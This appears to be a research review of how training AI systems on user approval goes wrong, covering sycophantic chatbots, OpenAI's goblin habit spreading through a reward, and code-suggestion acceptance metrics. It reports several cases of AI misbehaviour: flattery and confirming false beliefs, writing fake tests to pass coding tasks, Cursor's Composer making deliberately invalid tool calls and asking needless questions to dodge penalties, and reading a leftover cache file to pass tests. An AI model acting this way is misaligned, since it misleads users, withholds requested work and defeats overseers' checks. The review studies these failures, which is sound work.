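| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the flattering chatbot higher but were less willing to apologise or make amends after talking to it. A company that chose between the two versions by their ratings would have picked the flattering one. Participants also described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery and discounted it.

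There are two reasons to read the results cautiously. In the first experiment, the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be wrong, so a reluctance to apologise was probably a mistake. In the second, nobody knew who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison chatbot was also too harsh to represent good advice, because its instructions described the user's actions as "morally unacceptable". The figures therefore compare a flattering chatbot with a scolding one, and a balanced adviser would fall somewhere in between.

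Two of the same researchers later helped to compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which laid out several perspectives without taking sides. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report an additional experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The researchers didn't measure willingness to apologise in this experiment, so it isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the scolding.

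### Weeks of agreement

In the three-week main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

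A loss of 0.20 SD is more than three times the average gain from leaving Facebook, but satisfaction with social contact is a much narrower measure than overall mood, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory outcome. Several other possible harms did not appear. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no less intellectually humble and did not rate themselves higher relative to the average person.

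In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. A single preference vote therefore combines feeling understood with getting objective advice, even though people can tell the two apart. When the researchers asked specifically about practical advice and new perspectives, participants rated the sycophantic and neutral chatbots about equally. A company could reward flattery less by asking users these narrower questions.

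First impressions can also mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a related trait, a chatbot's tendency to seek a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. They varied its strength by directly changing the model's internal activity, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

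After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, that lead had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased and averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

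Ratings also peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. This limits how far a company can go wrong by chasing approval, because too much warmth eventually lowers ratings. The same participants did not find relationship-seeking versions any more helpful than cold ones, so here too warmth did less to raise ratings of helpfulness than to win approval.

### How users rate risky conversations with Claude

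Experiments assign people a chatbot and often a topic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users choose for themselves, examining 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks. No researcher read an individual user's conversation.

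The study calls a conversation disempowering if it moves people away from accurate beliefs or from their own values. The first risk is reality distortion, as when the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is following them. The second is value judgement distortion, when someone lets the chatbot decide what is right or whether their partner is a bad person. The third is action distortion, when someone hands over decisions that depend on their own values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it. The study could mostly measure only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what happened next.

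Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them. The risk was concentrated in personal topics, with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showing at least a moderate level of one of the risks, compared with under 1% for software development. These counts are rough. The grader's ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many "moderate" cases could have been graded "severe".

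Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so people rating some topics more generously than others doesn't fully explain it.

Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts in a way that didn't fit their own values. This drop is less informative than it seems, because the main sign of such cases was regret ("it wasn't me"), and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average. They believed Claude had told them the truth, so they had no reason to complain, and collecting more thumbs-up ratings would not reveal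 this kind of harm.

These findings do not show that the same users would have liked a more careful answer less, because each saw only the answer Claude gave. The researchers tested part of this question on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. They used best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* replies from Claude and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, in this case one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Increasing *n* did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the reward model had not simply learned users' preference for such replies, but it did not protect against them either.

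### Heavy use and assigned use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT shortly before the April update. Their survey of voice mode users, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from the heaviest users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Heavy users were also somewhat more distressed by changes to its voice or personality.

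The researchers then ran a trial in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They gave each participant a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result does not show that longer use caused these outcomes. Someone who has a bad month may talk to a chatbot more because of it.

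*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full comparisons between the assigned versions, which point in a different direction. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for text. This increase came without obvious harm. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users (by 0.03 points on a four-point scale) and less dependent (by 0.11 points on a five-point scale).

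Those estimates leave out part of the voice's effect, because they compare people who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT, and the voice changed how long people talked. People who had personal conversations were a little lonelier but a little less dependent on the chatbot than those who had open-ended ones. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but that could have been due to the season.

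### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

After the April episode, OpenAI began to score sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, GPT-5's standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

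The live results resemble those of the test, in which the score fell by 64%, and this is reassuring. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If similar software graded the training and the A/B tests, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to flatter in ways the software doesn't detect. The figures also count flattering answers and don't measure whether users made better decisions.

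In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that after an update, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on the first test and from 27.3% to 92.6% on the second. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores overstate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced answers that fell short by 65% to 80% overall, a smaller improvement than on the two tests.

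Testing with a fixed set of messages can also miss how a chatbot behaves when it has information about the user. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation also raised it, even if that conversation was with a different person. A long stretch of neutral text lowered it slightly. In 2025 OpenAI had no such evidence about the effect of ChatGPT's memory. A company that tests its chatbot without a profile or history will probably find less flattery than its regular users get.

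### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users objected to losing GPT-4o and said it had helped them. Yang and colleagues describe a backlash from people who had come to depend on it.

These users' testimony deserves more weight than a thumbs-up rating. Many of them were judging months of use, and they may know of benefits that no questionnaire covers, such as company during an illness. The warmth may also have done some good, since people in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot than to the neutral one. No trial has followed people who chose GPT-4o themselves and relied on it for a year.

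But people can want to keep a chatbot without having benefited from it. Suppose a woman's mood is 60 out of 100 while she uses GPT-4o, would have been 60 if she had never used it, and drops to 50 for some months when it disappears. She is right to protest, because losing it lowers her mood by 10 points, even though using it never made her happier than she would have been without it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment similarly grew without a measurable benefit. Familiarity may be enough to start that attachment. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot for five days, and found that feelings of closeness depended more on repeated use than on whether the chatbot knew anything about them.

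The protesters also don't represent all GPT-4o users. People who found it boring or noticed that it had misled them had little reason to campaign for it, while people it had misled without their noticing might well have joined, like the Claude users who gave a thumbs-up to answers that supported their false beliefs. Even with a representative sample, we would still have to decide whether to judge GPT-4o by what people wanted before they became attached to it or by what they wanted afterwards.

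If losing such a model is itself what hurts users, that is a reason to withdraw it gradually and with warning, whether or not it ever benefited them. It is a weaker reason to train the next model to behave the same way. A company could learn more by retiring a model on randomly chosen dates for different users and surveying all of them for several months. If users who lost it early recovered while others still had it, the harm came mainly from the loss itself. If they stayed worse off, the model had been giving them something its replacement did not.

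## How did a reward for one chatbot personality spread to others?

OpenAI has not shown which training signal made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it later traced another habit to a particular reward. Newer ChatGPT models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward signal meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. The reward applied only when Nerdy was on, but the habit also became more common in answers without that personality. The habit did little harm, but few cases of a reward changing a deployed model in unintended ways have been measured as well.

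### Where the goblins were

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the rise alarming at the time. It has not published the underlying rates, so it is unclear how common either word had become.

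GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at which answers contained the word. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. If ChatGPT gives *N* responses containing *M* mentions in total, the averages per response are

Nerdy: 0.667*M* / 0.025*N* ≈ 26.7 *M*/*N*

all others: 0.333*M* / 0.975*N* ≈ 0.34 *M*/*N*

A Nerdy response therefore accounted for about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

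That ratio doesn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy personality's instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which encourages odd metaphors. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

The change between models is harder to explain by users' interests, because Nerdy's users are unlikely to have become forty times as interested in goblins between two releases. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% (about fortyfold) under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

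### Auditing the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the fantasy-game explanation. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the advantage was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If the reward had no bias and each dataset were a fair coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also looked at an unstated number of other rewards, and the more it looked at, the likelier one was to stand out by luck. That is less of a concern here because the Nerdy reward was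 already the main suspect.

The audit doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style that often came with them. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "a little goblin in your settings" with "a small error in your settings" in an answer and scoring it again. The effect on the model would be similar either way. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" because goodbyes tended to accompany heart reactions, and goblins could similarly have spread because they tended to accompany jokes.

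Even a small advantage in reward can make a word much more common. In the idealised formula used earlier for GPT-4o's flattery, a lead of 0.05 under strong optimisation pressure (β = 50) multiplies the odds of an answer by e^2.5, or about 12. A word that appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers would then appear in about 12 of every 1,000.

The reward probably amplified an existing habit. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces, so the model must have used the word occasionally beforehand. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would be well before GPT-5.1. "Gremlin" is also an old joke about machines. British airmen blamed gremlins for unexplained faults in the 1920s.

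### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

Each ChatGPT personality is a set of instructions given to the same neural network before the conversation, so training under one personality changes the parameters that all of them use.

OpenAI tracked goblin and gremlin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the instructions. This is compatible with the Nerdy rate being 78 times as high. For example, if mentions rose from 7.8 to 78 per 1,000 Nerdy answers and from 0.1 to 1 per 1,000 other answers, both rates would have grown tenfold and the ratio between them would have stayed at 78.

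Mentions changed less evenly across personalities in the released models, rising far more under Nerdy than under Friendly and falling under Professional. Other changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may account for some of the difference, and instructions to be efficient or professional may suppress metaphors.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through which the habit could have spread further:

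1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model writes goblins more often in later training samples.
4. Engineers reuse some of those samples as example answers for fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model becomes more likely to mention goblins.

Such reuse is normal practice at OpenAI, as its account of the GPT-4o update showed. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

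The spread during reinforcement learning was measured directly. A feedback loop through model-generated fine-tuning data is also plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it added. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI doesn't say what share of the fine-tuning data came from models.

### Teaching other models to say "goblin"

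In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one system prompt at a time, and then measured how often the models used the word under that prompt and others. When they trained under a "playful mentor" prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt, where the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

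This can be consistent with OpenAI's account, because a habit with a low percentage rate outside Nerdy can still appear in a great many ordinary conversations. For example, if the rate were 62% under Nerdy and 0.8% elsewhere, the difference would also be about 61 points and the ratio would still be about 78.

Training under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit much more widely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have a default persona that influences their answers under every prompt, and that training close to this default changes all the other personas. To prevent that, they penalized changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt.

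| Model | Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

If a model had first learned to say "goblin" with no system prompt, later goblin training under a specific prompt also raised mentions under other prompts. With that earlier training, the gap in mentions between the training prompt and the others, averaged over three prompts, fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's loop could have worked like this if recycled answers had already taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. However, these experiments trained small models on explicit examples, whereas OpenAI's reward only made some answers more likely than others.

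Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a faulty grader let a model pass coding tasks by writing a fake test. After training under a programmer prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% with the penalty, 45.4% without it, and 38.0% originally.

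A reward can also change traits other than the one it targets. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed models toward 24 traits, one at a time, by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of these side effects only 64% of the time.

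The Nerdy reward may therefore have changed more than the model's choice of metaphors. Bogdanovici asks what happened to the overfamiliar tone that users had originally complained about, but OpenAI reported figures only for mentions of creatures.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The other personalities' average rate of goblin mentions was 0.34 times the overall average, so total mentions would have fallen by about 66% if Nerdy users had switched to those personalities and nothing else had changed. OpenAI's chart shows a large drop for GPT-5.4 at that point.

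GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did when Nerdy was not in use. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Removing Nerdy took away its instructions, but it didn't undo the effects of training on the existing model or remove mentions of the creatures from the next model's training data.

OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo notes that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5, but removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause in later models.

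In its account, OpenAI does not report how often a model trained after those changes mentions goblins. Even if the mentions stopped, that would not show whether the reward or the recycled data had contributed more, because OpenAI changed both.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

Outsiders usually have to infer a reward's influence from finished models. For example, researchers have long suspected that training on people's preferences made chatbots overuse "delve" and "intricate". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) cites work that found no evidence that the overuse came from the models' architecture, the way they select words, or their raw training data. That work did not settle whether preference training was the cause.

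*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had somewhat better evidence, because it compared models at successive stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.78% before the later stages to 56.66% after them. This still doesn't show which reward was responsible, because many things change between stages and the study did not alter any reward.

OpenAI's account is stronger than the explanations for "delve" and its own explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI could examine the suspected reward directly and follow the habit through training under both conditions. The account still lacks a second training run that differs only in leaving out the Nerdy reward. If mentions of goblins also increased in that run, something other than the reward would be responsible.

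*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers trained models on scores from AI judges with hidden preferences, such as a favourite animal, and the models picked up those preferences. In two set-ups, removing only the part of the reward that differed between judges stopped the transfer, although that part made up just a few per cent of the reward's variance. A reward can therefore look almost entirely sensible and still pass on an unwanted trait, so OpenAI would learn more from removing the creature bonus alone than from removing the whole Nerdy reward.

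Almost all the data on the goblins come from OpenAI. LM Arena found evidence of the habit in its own traffic, but that traffic can't reveal the cause. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of experiments by an outsider on five GPT models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and the tester mistakenly took the results as evidence against a training artefact. Ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If goblins appear in 1 answer in 100, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. Several of the other prompts asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor.

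### Why flattery is harder to trace

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a text search. Each personality's share of the mentions, the reward audit and the tracking during training all depended on sorting answers by whether they contained the word. Most of the work needed no judgement, though someone had to read the answers that mentioned frogs to see which mentions were legitimate.

Counting stock phrases cannot detect flattery because, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, it measures only the surface of an answer. To identify sycophancy, an evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. The evaluator cannot tell whether "Great plan" is flattery or useful feedback without knowing whether the plan is good. Researchers have also defined sycophancy in at least five ways, and two of the tests that Wu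 and colleagues review rank models differently.

A company can have another model judge millions of answers, but that judge's errors can hide a change. Suppose flattery rises from 0.1% of answers to 0.3%, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. The flagged share rises from about 2.1% to 2.3%, an increase of only 9%, even though flattery has tripled. If the judge also scores the rewarded warm tone favorably, an audit may miss the problem altogether.

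*The goblins are the paperclips* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed this leak only because it took the form of a single noun. Other leaks might change how a model formats its answers or how often it uses a tool. The essay concludes that leaks are probably much more common than the ones people notice. Nobody has counted them in live models, but the side effects that Hunter and colleagues measured make the conclusion plausible.

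## Does accepting AI code suggestions mean more gets done?

Companies that sell AI coding assistants have often judged them by acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, even though people can run a program to see whether it works. Acceptance rate correlates weakly with how productive programmers feel, and a company can raise it without increasing the amount of useful code programmers get.

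### From a pause in typing to an accepted suggestion

When a programmer pauses, a completion tool such as GitHub Copilot sends the nearby code to a language model, which predicts what comes next. The editor shows the prediction in grey after the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to reject it.

The tool records each of these steps. The table gives averages per user over four weeks in early 2022. They come from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub's own staff.

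| Stage | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged ten minutes later | 382 |
| Accepted and completely unchanged ten minutes later | 241 |

The acceptance rate was therefore 504/1,872, or 27%.

Companies adopted acceptance rate as a measure partly because the alternatives are difficult. Programmers can write the same function correctly in many ways, so software can't easily grade a suggestion by comparing it with a reference answer. Acceptance is very easy to record, and it seems natural that a tool is more helpful if people accept more of its suggestions.

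In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) used acceptance of suggestions as their indicator of productivity. The 934,533 Copilot users they studied accepted nearly 30% of suggestions. They estimated that productivity gains from such tools could add more than $1.5 trillion to world GDP by 2030. The fifth of users who had been least active on GitHub accepted 31.9% of suggestions, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth. The researchers took this to mean that less experienced developers benefit more, but it could also mean that they are worse at spotting bad suggestions.

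### Do people who accept more feel more productive?

To check the measure, Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with twelve statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The average was each respondent's productivity score.

Acceptance rate correlated with this score at 0.24, the highest of any measure the researchers tried. Differences in acceptance therefore accounted for about 6% (0.24²) of the variation in the score between users. The share of accepted suggestions that were still unchanged after ten minutes had zero correlation with the score. This surprised the researchers, who had reasoned that people waste time when they accept code and then have to delete it. They suggest that a rough draft to rework may be more useful than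 an obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

The result could also reflect enthusiasm, since someone who likes Copilot may accept more suggestions and answer a survey more positively whether or not it helps their work. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the past were more likely to accept new ones, so the acceptance rate depends partly on the developer.

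The GitHub study validated acceptance of suggestions against developers' own sense of their productivity, which is also a proxy. The true objective is to produce working software sooner, and only a timed trial can show whether developers who feel more productive are doing that. Ziegler and colleagues made the same point, citing a small earlier study in which developers liked Copilot but finished no faster.

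The study also compared different users of the same tool, whereas a company has to choose between versions of the tool. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) found that programmers worked faster with the larger of two CodeLlama models but accepted only 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. That difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but the more useful model did not have the higher rate.

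### How acceptance can rise while useful code falls

The simplest way to raise the acceptance rate is to hide suggestions that programmers will probably reject. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict rejections, using Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Programmers had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. The model could have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones.

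Out of every 100 suggestions, 47.1 would then remain visible. The hidden ones would include 52.9 × 0.087 = 4.6 that programmers had accepted, so the number accepted would fall from 22.5 to 17.9. Yet the acceptance rate would rise to 17.9/47.1 = 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, but their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 of them.)

Losing a fifth of the accepted suggestions may still be a good trade, because people spend time reading the bad ones. By the same paper's reasoning, showing a suggestion saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above

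*p*\* = (time checking it + time waiting for it) / (time writing the code by hand − time editing the accepted suggestion).

If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, there is no wait, writing the code by hand takes 30 seconds and editing the suggestion takes 10, then *p*\* = 5/(30 − 10) = 25%. A company can't easily find this threshold, though. The researchers' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, and the acceptance rate keeps rising as the company raises the threshold, even when it is already far too high.

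Shorter suggestions can also raise measured acceptance. Ziegler and colleagues warned that splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves in sequence would probably turn one acceptance into two, with no benefit to the user. Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a system that picks the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance would favour short ones. They scored every possible opening fragment of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word). They trained their predictor only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

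Both effects appear in this invented comparison of two versions of a tool.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 600 |
| Suggestions accepted | 250 | 240 |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 40% |
| Average length | 60 characters | 30 characters |
| Share of accepted code retained | 50% | 80% |
| Total code retained | 7,500 characters | 5,760 characters |

Users accept a larger share of Version B's suggestions and keep more of what they accept, but they end up with 23% less code. Counting retained characters would show this, though verbose code scores higher on that measure.

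### Training on acceptance

In *The road to better completions* (October 2025), GitHub says it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead wrote long completions padded with comments, until GitHub began to penalise unnecessary comments.

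Cursor, which makes a competing code editor, trains its completion model, Tab, directly on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in September 2025 with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

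0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect their reactions for the next round of training.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). GitHub published similar figures in November 2025 for its "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code. The table's last column combines the other two, treating both as relative changes.

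| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. They saw fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a benefit, and GitHub's users had complained of getting too many. But neither company reported whether programmers finished their work sooner.

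### How Cursor's agent avoided bad scores

Cursor also makes Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described training the agent on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score without helping users.

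Cursor's agent, Composer, calls tools to do things such as read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those calls could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question scores better on average. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor's engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. They do not say how they found the broken tool calls or how long either behavior lasted.

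Tab's reward is deliberately set to zero when it makes no suggestion, because an unwanted suggestion interrupts someone who is typing. The same reward for doing nothing has a different effect on an agent, because the person has asked for a change and is waiting for it.

Cursor argues that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in simulations, because real users object. Users may well have objected to the needless questions, but according to the published account, monitoring revealed the problem. In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the trained version's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These measures are probably close to those used in the reward, so they are weak evidence that users got more done.

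When automated tests replace users' reactions, a model can still score well without doing the intended work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and pass tests. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found such workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

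### What happens to the code afterwards

Developers soon delete much of the AI-generated code they accept. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. An acceptance rate counts the abandoned completions as successes. The 31% figure may overstate how often developers abandon accepted code, because the researchers selected completions that developers seemed to have edited.

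Developers don't always notice this extra work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found in editor logs that deletions grew by about 102 a month for AI users and 7.6 for non-users, but half of the people surveyed said AI had not changed how often they edited their code. People who write more code may also delete more, so the logs don't show that the AI's code was bad, but they suggest that surveys like GitHub's can miss some of the extra work.

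AI code suggestions may also create more work for the people who review code. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had given its engineers a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. After the mandate, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also reported a heavier review burden, and those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up.

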